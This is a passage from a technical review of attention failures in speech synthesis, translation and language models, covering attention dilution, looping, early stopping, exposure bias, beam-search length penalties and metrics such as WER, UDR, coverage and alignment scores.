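$$\alpha_j = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}e_j - \tau\right]_+^2$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. If one position scores 5 and the others 0, $\tau$ is 1.5 and that position gets all the weight, however long the input. The full method, ASEntmax, also multiplies each head's scores by a separately learned factor that depends on length and content. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests longer than the training examples.

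| Attention | Hidden number, 8 times training length | Harder version, 4 times | Copying, 64 times | Sorting, 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.8 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 0.0 |
| Softmax with scaled scores | 75.2 | 14.8 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Entmax | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| ASEntmax | 97.4 | 25.4 | 86.6 | 79.7 |

Giving some positions exactly zero attention is not enough by itself. Plain entmax was about as bad as softmax at finding the hidden number and much worse at copying, probably because a fixed scale can cut off too much or too little as the input grows. The scaled softmax did best at copying, which is the task most like reading a text aloud. Every method failed at sorting inputs eight times the training length.

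Softmax also has a practical advantage. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, scales the attention scores rather than replacing softmax, because replacements need specialised code that is incompatible with the usual fast attention software. None of the work described here has tested these remedies comparably on speech or translation.

### Several positions that score alike

Unusual content can spread attention even in a short sentence. He et al. describe a synthesiser that, on text unlike its training data, gave several alignments similar probabilities instead of selecting one position. The context vector became an average over these alignments, and the speech was unintelligible.

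Suppose a sentence has 40 phonemes, of which four score 5 and the rest score 0. Each of the four gets a weight of 0.24, and the other 36 share the remaining 6%. Attention is spread out almost entirely because the four are tied, not because the sentence is long. Doubling all the scores gives each of the four a weight of 0.25, so the context vector is still their average. If one of them scored slightly higher, a large enough multiplier would single it out, but it might well be the wrong phoneme.

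The decoder has mostly learned to produce sound from vectors that represent one phoneme or a smooth transition between neighbouring phonemes. An average of the vectors for an "s", a "k", an "m" and an "o" from different parts of the sentence may not resemble any of these.

Sharpening therefore offers a rough way to tell the two problems apart. If the correct position still scores highest but has lost weight to many lower-scoring positions, sharper attention restores its weight, as happened with the location-aware recogniser on joined recordings. If several positions score about the same, sharper attention only favours one of them, which may be the wrong one. The two problems can also occur together, since a longer text usually contains more positions that resemble the right one.

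### How a blur reaches the next step

In a location-aware model, the decoder computes its next state from its current state, the context vector and the latest output. If the context vector is an average of several phonemes, the new state contains only a vague record of which one the model has just spoken. The next scores depend on that state, so they too may not favour any one position.

The weights also affect the next step directly, because the trained filters slide over them to find the previous focus. If the weights are all equal, the filters return the same numbers everywhere except near the ends of the input. The location term then cannot distinguish between positions elsewhere, and the model has to find its place there by content alone. It may recover at a distinctive word, but if ambiguous content caused the attention to spread, the model may have little to help it recover.

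Monotonic attention can stay in place or move forward, but never back. With soft weights it can spread out even more directly, because it calculates each set of weights from the last. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model always gives staying and moving equal probability, so that at each step half the weight at every position stays and half moves one position forward. Starting from a single position, the weights become (0.5, 0.5), then (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), then (0.125, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125). After 20 steps, which is a quarter of a second of speech in Tacotron 2, no position has a weight above 0.18. The weights remain concentrated where the probability of either staying or moving is close to 1. He and colleagues show an example in which the alignment of a synthesiser with soft monotonic attention gradually collapsed on unfamiliar text.

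### Three meanings of "collapse"

Entropy measures how spread out the weights are:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when one position has all the weight and $\ln L$ when all $L$ positions have the same weight. If one position scores 5 and the rest score 0, the entropy rises from 1.5 at 50 positions, where the maximum is 3.9, to 8.4 at 5,000, where the maximum is 8.5. Dividing the entropy by $\ln L$ makes different lengths comparable, and Vasylenko and colleagues define complete dispersion as this ratio approaching 1.

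In the attention collapse that listeners hear as gibberish, the attention weights have high entropy. In research on training transformers, "collapse" refers to two other problems, one of which is nearly the opposite.

| Term | What goes wrong | Where it usually appears | Entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention collapse | Attention settles on no input position | Speech synthesis, on unfamiliar text | High |
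| Entropy collapse | Attention fixes on a few positions, whatever the input | Training | Low |
| Rank collapse | The vectors of different tokens become nearly identical | Deep networks, often before or during training | High if uniform attention is the cause |

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyses entropy collapse and rank collapse in untrained networks. Entropy collapse makes training unstable, and sharpening attention would make it worse. Rank collapse can follow from uniform attention because every token then receives the same average. Residual connections, which add a token's earlier vector back to the result, help keep the tokens distinct.

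Rank collapse and entropy collapse can occur separately. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately produced rank collapse in small language models and included a check that entropy collapse did not occur.

Attention collapse and rank collapse can both involve a nearly uniform average, and Hayase and Karakida use "rank collapse" for weights that approach uniformity. In a speech synthesiser, though, the encoder's vectors may remain distinct while the decoder's attention does not focus on any of them.

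### High entropy in working models

A model can work well with high attention entropy. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) notes that broad attention lets a layer gather information from a wide context. In speech recognition, attending to several frames can help because a sound lasts for many frames. Chorowski and colleagues reduced their location-aware model's error rate on ordinary recordings from 18.0% to 17.6% by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that spreads the weight more evenly.

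Some outputs, such as the French "l'", don't correspond to a single source position, and a pause in synthesised speech may not correspond to any phoneme. Broad attention at such a step may be harmless, especially if it narrows again at the next word.

Many heads also do something other than alignment. In Zhou and colleagues' synthesiser nearly all of them did, so an average over all heads would mostly measure other activity. Some heads put most of their weight on an uninformative token, called an attention sink, when there is nothing useful to retrieve. If 90% of the weight is on a sink, the spread of the other 10% over the text may matter little. Such a head can have low overall entropy without aligning anything.

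Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared entropy with accuracy directly in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They trained language models of 345 million parameters on contexts of 8,000 tokens, then tested them on finding an item hidden in longer texts. The three models below used the same position codes. Two were sparse, meaning they first selected blocks of text and then attended within them. The entropy column gives the average change from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

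| Attention | Change in entropy | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | At 16,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.71 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.13 | 89% | 61% | 9% |
| HiLS | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 16,000 tokens, full attention still found almost every item, even though its entropy had changed over five times as much as that of Native Sparse Attention. Full attention's accuracy fell to zero only at much greater lengths. Scaling its scores with length halved the change in entropy and restored part of the lost accuracy, so dilution contributed to the failure. Native Sparse Attention failed instead because, as the text grew, it ranked the block containing the answer first much less often, and its attention stayed concentrated on the wrong blocks.

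## How earlier output causes loops and early stopping

A wrong output from the decoder can also send attention to the wrong part of the input at the next step, because the output changes the decoder's state and the attention scores depend on that state.

In the earlier example, "call me back then call me later", one wrong step can cause a loop. Suppose the decoder has just produced the second "call me", but attention continues from the first, so it outputs "back" instead of "later". Its last three words are now "call me back", as they were near the start of the sentence, so its state is similar and attention again moves to "then". From there the decoder produces "call me" again and, because its state is much the same as last time, probably makes the same mistake. It repeats "call me back then" and never reaches "later", after which it would normally stop.

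If the decoder makes the opposite mistake and skips from the first "call me" straight to "later", it stops early. Its output, "Call me later", is a complete sentence, and its attention is on the last word of the input. In training, the end-of-sequence token usually came next in this situation, so the decoder gives it a high probability and stops.

Neither loops nor early stopping would show up under teacher forcing, because the decoder would receive the correct word after its mistake and only one word would be wrong.

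### Exposure bias

The harm from exposure bias, the mismatch between teacher forcing and actual use, depends on whether the model can recover from a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake and the model never recovers, 37% of outputs are correct after 100 steps ($0.99^{100}$). If it always recovers at the next step, about 1% of steps are wrong, however long the output.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this mismatch contributes to hallucination, by which they mean a translation that is at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They trained German–English transformers on medical texts and tested them on medical texts and on four unfamiliar domains: IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They first used teacher forcing, then continued with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model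 generates several translations $\tilde{y}$ of each source $x$ and training reduces their expected error:

$$R = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much a translation differs from the reference $y$. It is based on BLEU, a score for how many word sequences the two share. Since the model learns from its own translations, the mismatch disappears.

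In the unfamiliar domains, the extra training reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26% of translations in the better pair of models and from 35% to 29% in the other. On medical texts, the teacher-forced models hallucinated 1% to 2% of the time. One of these models translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines".

To see why a model would continue with such a sentence, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. In the unfamiliar domains, the teacher-forced model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two probabilities were about the same, so the source did not lead the model back to the correct translation after a wrong start. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap at later words.

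The same pattern explains why beam search, which keeps the $k$ best partial outputs at each step, can cause more hallucinations when $k$ is larger, even though a wider search should give better translations. As $k$ rose from 1 to 50, the hallucination rate rose from 27% to 39% with the better teacher-forced model and from 24% to 32% with Minimum Risk Training. A large beam is more likely to keep a bad start through the first few steps, and after that, continuing it lowers its score only slightly.

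Exposure bias is at most a partial explanation, because most of the hallucinations remained after Minimum Risk Training. This training also rewards good whole translations directly, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich counted translations unrelated to the source, not loops or omissions.

Researchers disagree about whether errors generally accumulate. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports that a teacher-forced model predicted late words about as well as early ones when given correct earlier text, but its own long outputs were much worse. The paper attributes this difference mainly to exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses an analysis based on imitation learning and also concludes that teacher-forced models accumulate errors.

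He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found little sign that errors accumulate. They gave a transformer language model either real Wikipedia text or text it had generated, and compared the quality of its continuations. The scores differed by less than 1%, and the difference barely changed as the earlier text grew from 20 to 60 words. Even when the words of the earlier text were shuffled, the model soon wrote reasonable sentences.

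Recovering from an error is easier when continuing a Wikipedia article than in translation or speech synthesis, because the continuation only has to make sense. A speech synthesiser has to return to the exact word where it went wrong, or it can skip a line even if it speaks fluently again.

### Loops that start from correct text

A loop can start without a mistake. The first copy of a looping sentence is often a good sentence, but the model is then too likely to generate it again.

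In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its words, using a language model trained on Wikipedia. They gave it text such as "I love oranges. I love" and compared the probability of "oranges" with its probability after "I love" alone. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random word generator, repeating each sentence up to 100 times. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, even in the random sentences. Further copies raised the probability more, until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the ones a model produces when it always picks the most probable word.

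How much the model repeats itself depends heavily on how it picks its words. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its output were duplicates. When it drew words at random from the more probable ones, the figure was about 1.5%, close to the 1.1% in human text. The model and its teacher-forced training were the same in both cases, so exposure bias alone cannot explain the loops. Random choice helps because a single different word breaks the match with the earlier sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues point out that He, Zhang and colleagues also drew words at random, which may be why their model recovered so well.

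Exposure bias may still make a loop harder to leave. Only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia corpus immediately repeat the one before, so the model had almost no examples of how text continues after a repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated training sentences to create such examples, and trained the model to halve the probability of each word with every copy. With greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Another method, which lowers the probability of words and phrases already used, reduced the share to 0.05%, but its output was often barely related to the prompt.

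*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) divides the explanations for loops into two groups. One attributes loops to repetition in the training text, which correlates strongly with repetition in the output. The other attributes them to copying mechanisms inside the trained network, such as the induction heads described earlier. The two are compatible, since the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form. An induction head would produce the "oranges" result directly, by finding the earlier "I love" and copying the next word.

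Translation models more often have the opposite problem. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022) contrasts the length bias of translation models with the excessive repetition of story generators. Earlier work attributed the difference to how tightly the input determines the output, but Riley and Chiang note that the evidence for this always involved many confounding variables.

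### Learning when to stop

Learning to predict the end-of-sequence token can itself make a model worse at long outputs. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training examples ended with this token. In testing, they blocked the token and cut each output at the best length, so that they compared the models only on content.

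The first task was to close brackets in the right order. The models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and were tested on strings about ten times longer than those in training. With brackets nested up to six deep, the model trained with the end token scored 0.68 and the one trained without it scored 0.98.

In the second task, SCAN, the model translates commands into actions, so "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". The table shows the percentage of outputs that were completely correct for commands that need more actions than any training command.

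| Network and longest training output | With end token, stops by itself | With end token, cut at the right length | Without end token, cut at the right length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| LSTM, 28 actions | 64 | 77 | 97 |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| Transformer, 28 actions | 0 | 57 | 85 |

The 28-action results are the fairer comparison because the 22-action training set lacked one type of command that makes up about 80% of the test. The transformer's main problem was stopping too early. Blocking the end token raised its score from 0% to 57%, but training without the token raised it to 85%, so training with the token had also affected the content of the output.

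When models that had learned the end token were prevented from stopping past the training length, they tended to repeat the last action or produce unrelated ones. Newman and colleagues plotted the LSTM's internal states and found that they stayed in one small region once the end token became the most probable output, while the states of the model trained without the token kept moving. Early stopping and repetition can therefore have the same cause, and forbidding an early stop may produce a loop instead. The result also supports Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that a counter in the decoder ends outputs too soon even when attention is correct.

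In German–English translation, the effect nearly disappeared. For an LSTM trained on sentences of up to 25 words, choosing the best stopping point raised BLEU on longer sentences from 16.2 to 20.3, but a model trained without the end token scored 20.1. Newman and colleagues suspect that real sentences contain other clues to their length, which both models learned.

### How beam search scores length

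The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token lowers it. To avoid favouring short outputs, beam search usually divides the log-probability by a power of the length:

$$\text{score}(Y) = \frac{\log P(Y \mid X)}{|Y|^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ applies no correction, while $\alpha = 1$ makes the score the average log-probability per token, which can favour a loop. Suppose a correct output has five tokens, including the end token, each with a probability of 0.7. A looping output begins with the same first four tokens, followed by a token that restarts the phrase, with a probability of 0.2. The next 14 repeated tokens have a probability of 0.95 each, because repetition reinforces itself, and the end token has a probability of 0.3.

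| Output | Tokens | Log-probability | Score with $\alpha = 0$ | Score with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | −1.78 | **−1.78** | −0.36 |
| Looping | 20 | −4.96 | −4.96 | **−0.25** |

The looping output is 24 times less probable but has the better average, because its many high-probability tokens offset the one unlikely step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the correct output would again score higher (−0.80 against −1.11).

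The same average can also reward omissions. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*, argue that a translation gets a better score if it drops words the model finds hard, as long as the rest still reads well. The main check on this is the end token, which should have a low probability when part of the source is missing from the translation.

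Suppose a model has translated 20 words with an average log-probability of −0.3, and the last sentence would add ten words with an average of −0.9. If the end token has a probability close to 1 after the full translation, the full translation scores −15/31, or −0.48. Stopping before the last sentence scores worse only if the end token has a probability below 1.6% at that point. This threshold falls as the missing sentence gets longer, reaching 0.2% for a sentence of 20 words.

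Shao and colleagues first tested this on an artificial language of three words, one with a predictable translation and two with less predictable ones. The models were less confident about stopping when content was missing. Their confidence fell less than proportionally as more words were missing, so the penalty for stopping early was often too small. In artificial documents, the least predictable word made up 44% of the omitted sentences, compared with about a third of the source overall.

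They then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a decoder-only language model, to translate Chinese into English. It left something out in 9.7% of 300 sentences and 14% of 100 documents, and half of the omissions in documents came at the end. Their remedy increases the penalty whenever the end token is not clearly more probable than the next-best token. This reduced omissions to 6.7% of sentences and 10% of documents, while the share of documents with repeated content rose from 4% to 5%. The new penalty corrected nine of the omissions in the 300 sentences. Raising $\alpha$ to 2.5 instead corrected five and changed twice as many sentences, often just making them wordier. The new penalty can only affect which translation is chosen from those still in the beam, so it rarely helps when the omission comes early.

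In these cases, evidence that the translation was incomplete was often available to the model, but the scoring rule outweighed it. Misaligned attention may contribute to such omissions, but they can occur without it.

### How an error starts and how it continues

A wrong output and the errors that follow it may have different causes. In *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied synthesisers built on language models, which produce speech as a sequence of sound tokens. They hypothesise that many errors begin when the text has too little influence on the choice of a token. Once the wrong token is part of the earlier output, the speech may not return to the right place even if the text regains its influence.

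To measure the text's influence, they ran the same model twice at each step, with the same earlier sound but with and without the text. If $p$ is the prediction with the text and $q$ the prediction without it, two quantities follow:

$$I_i = \sum_x p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \qquad\qquad G_i = \ln\frac{p(\hat{x}_i)}{q(\hat{x}_i)}$$

$I_i$ measures how much the text changes the whole prediction, and $G_i$ measures how much the text raises the log-probability of the token $\hat{x}_i$ that the model chose. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.6 with the text and 0.2 without it, $G_i$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The researchers measured both in CosyVoice2, a recent synthesiser, on difficult Chinese sentences. They used a speech recogniser to find the wrong characters and compared the first error in each sentence with the correct character before it.

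| Part of the speech | Average $I$ | Average $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Token just before the correct character | 0.949 | 1.244 |
| Token just before the first wrong character | 0.876 | 1.007 |
| All correct characters | 0.885 | 1.095 |
| All wrong characters | 0.934 | 1.130 |

Just before the first error, the text made the chosen token about 2.7 times as likely, compared with 3.5 times before the correct character. Across all wrong characters, the text had slightly more influence than across correct ones, which fits the idea that it was acting on earlier output that already contained errors. But the differences are small, the recogniser's timings are approximate, and wrong characters may simply be harder to pronounce. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

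Their decoding method provides a more direct test. It adds a bonus to the score of likely tokens that the text makes more probable:

$$\text{score}(x) = \ln p(x) + \alpha(1 - C_i)\max\left(0, \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus and is unrelated to the length exponent above. $C_i$ is the total probability that the text-free prediction gives to the 25 leading candidates, so the bonus shrinks when the earlier sound alone already makes those tokens likely. On the difficult sentences, the character error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9% for CosyVoice2 and from 26.3% to 14.3% for Llasa, another synthesiser. Errors also fell for two other models. Sharpening the predictions alone helped CosyVoice2 on the difficult sentences, but one such setting raised its English error rate from 3.0% to 4.4%. Giving the text more influence therefore reduces errors, but because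 the bonus applies at every step, these results don't show whether it prevents errors or helps the model recover from them.

Ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracts the text-free prediction entirely, raised CosyVoice2's error rate to 8.7% and shortened its output by a third. The earlier audio also helps the model determine how long to hold a sound and how to join it to the next.

In text models, researchers have examined how a loop sustains itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that during a loop some attention heads fix on a short stretch of recently generated text. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so every repetition adds another nearly identical set. With RoPE, attention scores depend on content and distance. If the output repeats every $P$ tokens, the query and keys are almost the same as they were $P$ tokens ago and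 the distances between them are unchanged:

$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The model therefore attends to the same place in the phrase as before, which makes the same next word likely.

LoopGuard, the team's remedy, detects signs of a persistent loop and deletes the repeated text from the cache. The team tested it on prompts designed to cause loops, using greedy decoding and two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B. It cut the share of outputs that ended in a loop from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. Deleting parts of the cache all the time, not just during loops, still left 80% of outputs looping. These results are good evidence that the repeated text keeps a loop going, but weaker evidence about what starts one. Most outputs needed three to five interventions, so the models evidently kept falling back into repetition.

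*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. On 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, the share of looping outputs ranged from about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 62% for a small DeepSeek model. When verbatim repetition began, the models assigned almost all probability to a single next token at each step, and they then attended mostly to recent tokens and attention sinks. In loops of whole statements, the models repeated the same ideas in different words before they began copying exactly.

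This narrow attention is the opposite of the diffuse attention in the previous section, and sharpening it would strengthen the loop. In a decoder-only synthesiser, however, one attention head could have both problems at once. Suppose it spreads 95% of its weight evenly over the last five sound tokens and the other 5% evenly over 100 text tokens. Its attention to the text is completely uniform, but its overall entropy is 2.0 nats out of a possible 4.7, which looks fairly focused.

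## How skipping, repetition and collapse are measured

A decoder-only synthesiser can lose its place in the text while its attention entropy still looks normal. Every measure of these failures misses some of them, even the simplest, listening to the speech and counting the errors.

### Counting errors by ear

Listening tests usually use sentences that are likely to cause errors. *Deep Voice 3* (2017), a paper on an early attention-based synthesiser, used 100 such sentences, including dates, acronyms, web addresses and repeated words, and counted the words that its models repeated, mispronounced or skipped. Ren, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *FastSpeech*, used 50 sentences, among them eight single letters, "22222222 hello 22222222" and several spelled-out file paths. They counted each type of error at most once per sentence, so skipping one word counted the same as skipping half the sentence.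 Tacotron 2 repeated something in 4 of the 50 sentences, skipped something in 11, and did at least one of the two in 12.

He et al. counted errors by word. In their 292 hard sentences (9,047 words), Tacotron 2 lost 2,207 words to attention collapse, repeated 79 and skipped 22. A word inside a stretch of gibberish cannot also count as skipped, so the low number of skips does not show that the model rarely skips.

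Papers define the error categories differently. *Regotron* (2022), a paper on a variant of Tacotron 2, counts an error as a skip only if the sounds around the gap are correct. If several letters are missing or confused and the word is unintelligible, it counts the error as a mispronunciation. This would probably include some of what He and colleagues call attention collapse.

Small test sets can also miss rare failures. A synthesiser that fails on 6% of such sentences has about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right ($0.94^{50} = 0.045$). Shen, Jia and colleagues (2020) add in *Non-Attentive Tacotron* that hand-picked sentences may reflect one system's weaknesses, and that developers may tune their models to those sentences. They argue that even a one-in-a-million failure matters in a product with many customers. Nobody can listen to millions of sentences, so large tests need automatic measures.

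### What word error rate hides

The usual automatic measure for speech synthesis is the word error rate of a transcript. A speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech, and a program finds the smallest number of edits that turn the original text into the transcript. With $D$ deleted, $I$ inserted and $S$ substituted words in a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{D + I + S}{N}$$

Three very different readings of a 50-word text can have the same score:

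| Output | Deletions | Insertions | Substitutions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips ten words in a row | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Says a ten-word phrase twice | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| Gets ten scattered words wrong | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20% |

Reporting the three parts separately distinguishes these cases, but not all others. If a synthesiser reads "call me back tomorrow" as "call me call me", it has repeated two words and skipped two, but the errors are counted as two substitutions because that requires the fewest edits. This kind of miscount is probably common, since *Regotron* notes that a repeated word usually replaces another.

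Deletions can add at most 100% to the word error rate (WER), but insertions have no limit, so one long loop can dominate an average. A loop that adds 200 words to a 50-word text gives a WER of 400%.

Some researchers look for long runs of errors. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues define a skip as at least ten deleted words in a row, and a hallucination as at least 20 substituted or inserted words in a row. These thresholds separate cases where the model loses its place in the text from ordinary slips, which the researchers found equally common in short and long texts. But a nine-word deletion doesn't count as a skip, and long loops are grouped with invented text as hallucinations.

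*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the insertions of speech recognisers into repetition loops, added function words such as "the", and added content. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words, of which 43% belonged to loops, 48% were function words and 9% were content. The content category also includes misheard words that the alignment program scored as insertions. This is why it makes up 65% of the insertions of a CTC model that has no language model and rarely invents fluent text.

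A threshold can also combine differences in wording and meaning. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, label a transcript as a hallucination (fluent content with no basis in the audio) if its WER plus a score for difference in meaning exceeds 0.7. They tuned this limit on 1,950 hand-checked transcripts, 142 of which were hallucinations. Almost all the transcripts above the limit were hallucinations (a precision of 0.979), but the limit caught only 44% of the hallucinations. They chose it to get clean training examples for a detector. If it missed as large a share on other data, counting the transcripts above it would underestimate how often a model hallucinates by more than half.

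### Extra sound and extra text

Babble and silence often produce no words in a transcript, so WER can miss them. Shen and colleagues therefore measure the sound directly. They use forced alignment, in which a recogniser receives both the speech and the text and finds the stretch of audio that belongs to each token. The unaligned duration ratio (UDR) is

$$\text{UDR} = \frac{\text{total length of unaligned stretches longer than one second}}{\text{total length of the speech}}$$

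If a ten-second output contains three seconds of babble and a repeated word lasting 0.6 seconds, its UDR is 30%, because the repeated word is too short to count. If the recogniser cannot align the speech with the text at all, the UDR is 100%. Shen and colleagues measure skipped words and early stops with the word deletion rate, $D/N$, which is the deletion part of WER.

On 354,000 sentences, the researchers' version of Tacotron 2 had a UDR of 17.0% but an insertion rate of only 0.3%. In the examples they listened to, most of the extra audio was long babble or silence, often after the end of the sentence. The recogniser had evidently turned little of it into words.

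UDR measures the proportion of time that is unaligned, not the number of failures. Suppose each of 100 sentences takes five seconds to speak, but one runs on after its last word until it reaches the 120-second limit in these experiments. Then 115 of the 615 seconds are unaligned, so a failure in 1% of sentences gives a UDR of 19%. UDR also does not distinguish a loop from a long pause.

Both measures count some of the recogniser's own errors as failures, which is why Shen and colleagues describe them as upper bounds on the real failures. They are not strict upper bounds, however, because UDR leaves out short repetitions and a recogniser may fill in a skipped word from context.

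In speech recognition, the length of the transcript can reveal a loop even when no correct transcript is available. *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances* (Keung, Niu and colleagues, 2020) plots output characters against seconds of audio for 39,323 clips of everyday British conversation. Some outputs exceeded 100 characters per second, far faster than anyone speaks. The researchers flagged every output of at least 200 characters, which worked because each clip contained only 5 to 15 words.

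Neither the character rate nor the total character count is enough alone. One flagged transcript consisted mostly of "HU" and had 230 characters for 13.3 seconds of audio, or 17 characters per second, which a fast talker can reach. A fixed limit of 200 characters would flag correct transcripts of longer clips. Both checks also miss short loops and most skips, since a pause lowers the rate just as a skip does.

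### Coverage and diagonality

Measures on attention do not need a recogniser, and some can detect a problem before the output is finished. The coverage of an input token is the total attention it receives over all output steps:

$$C_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$$

In translation, a source word often corresponds to about one output word, so its coverage should be close to 1. A value near 0 suggests a skip and a value of 2 or more a repetition. *Confidence through Attention* (2017) turns this into a score for a whole sentence of $J$ source tokens:

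$$\text{CDP} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \ln\left(1 + (1 - C_j)^2\right)$$

A token with a coverage of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with 0.2 adds 0.49, and one with 2.5 adds 1.18. An earlier penalty from Google's translation system lowers the score only when a token receives too little attention, so repetition does not affect it.

In speech, the right coverage depends on how long a sound lasts. A phoneme that takes 12 frames should have a coverage of about 12, and a frame of silence in speech recognition may need none. *Espresso* (2019), a paper on speech recognition software, instead counts the audio frames whose coverage exceeds a threshold and gives higher scores to transcripts with more of them. This did not stop words from repeating, so the software also subtracts a penalty when a frame's coverage passes a second, higher threshold.

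Coverage doesn't measure order, so reading a sentence backwards gives the same values as reading it forwards. It can also fail to detect a complete collapse. If attention gives each of five words a weight of 0.2 at each of five steps, every word has a coverage of 1, which is a perfect score.

Diagonality measures how close the attention weights lie to the diagonal of the matrix. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020) scores each row by how near its weight is to the diagonal and averages over the rows. A related measure, which *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation* (2022) examines, adds up the weight in a band around the diagonal of an $N \times N$ matrix:

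$$D(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{|j-i| \le r(N-1)} A_{ij}$$

The final score is the area under $D(r)$ as the band widens from $r = 0$ to $r = 1$. A program approximates this area using the values of $D(r)$ at a limited number of band widths. Widening the band by 0.1 adds 2 positions when $N$ is 11 and 20 when $N$ is 101, so the calculation is much coarser for long inputs.

Both measures were designed for self-attention, where rows and columns are positions in the same sequence. In cross-attention, the matrix is rarely square, and the correct path rarely follows a straight diagonal. If a speaker pauses for a second near the start of a sentence, the correct path stays off that diagonal for some time afterwards, even when the model skips nothing.

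Ren and colleagues use a simpler focus rate to choose the most diagonal head in a transformer. It is the average, over all output frames, of the largest weight in the row:

$$F = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \max_t a_{s,t}$$

The focus rate measures how sharp attention is, so it detects a collapse but not a loop or a skip. A head that stays on one phoneme for the whole sentence scores close to 1, just as a clean diagonal does.

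Attention can also stop moving in speech recognition. Waldendorf and colleagues show an attention head that normally follows the audio but stays on the first few frames while the model outputs text that isn't in the audio. They measure this as the correlation between the attention weights at consecutive steps, which is high when attention hardly moves. They also measure the entropy of attention over the audio and over the text, and the share of attention that goes to the audio rather than the transcript so far.

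A simple classifier trained on all four measures detected hallucinations better than the model's own uncertainty did, but only on recordings from the same collection as the training data. On noisy telephone conversations, it flagged 76% of one model's transcripts, although only 21% were hallucinations by the researchers' threshold. By that threshold, about a quarter of the flagged transcripts were hallucinations, but the true share is probably higher because the threshold misses many. The range of normal attention evidently varies between recordings.

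### The Optimal Alignment Score

A path-based measure avoids the assumption that the correct alignment is straight. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-Based TTS Models via Attention Guidance*, take the block of weights $A$ from sound tokens to text tokens in a decoder-only synthesiser. They then find the path with the most attention on it, where each step either stays on the same text token or moves to the next. The method is dynamic programming, which builds the best path from the best shorter ones. The running total $d_{i,j}$ is the most attention that any allowed path can collect if it is on token $j$ at step $i$:

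$$d_{1,j} = A_{1,j} \qquad\qquad d_{i,j} = A_{i,j} + \max(d_{i-1,j-1},\ d_{i-1,j})$$

The best path ends at the highest total in the last row, and tracing the choices backwards gives its position $P_i$ at every step. The Optimal Alignment Score (OAS) is the path's share of all the attention to the text:

$$\text{OAS} = \frac{\sum_i A_{i,P_i}}{\sum_i \sum_j A_{i,j}}$$

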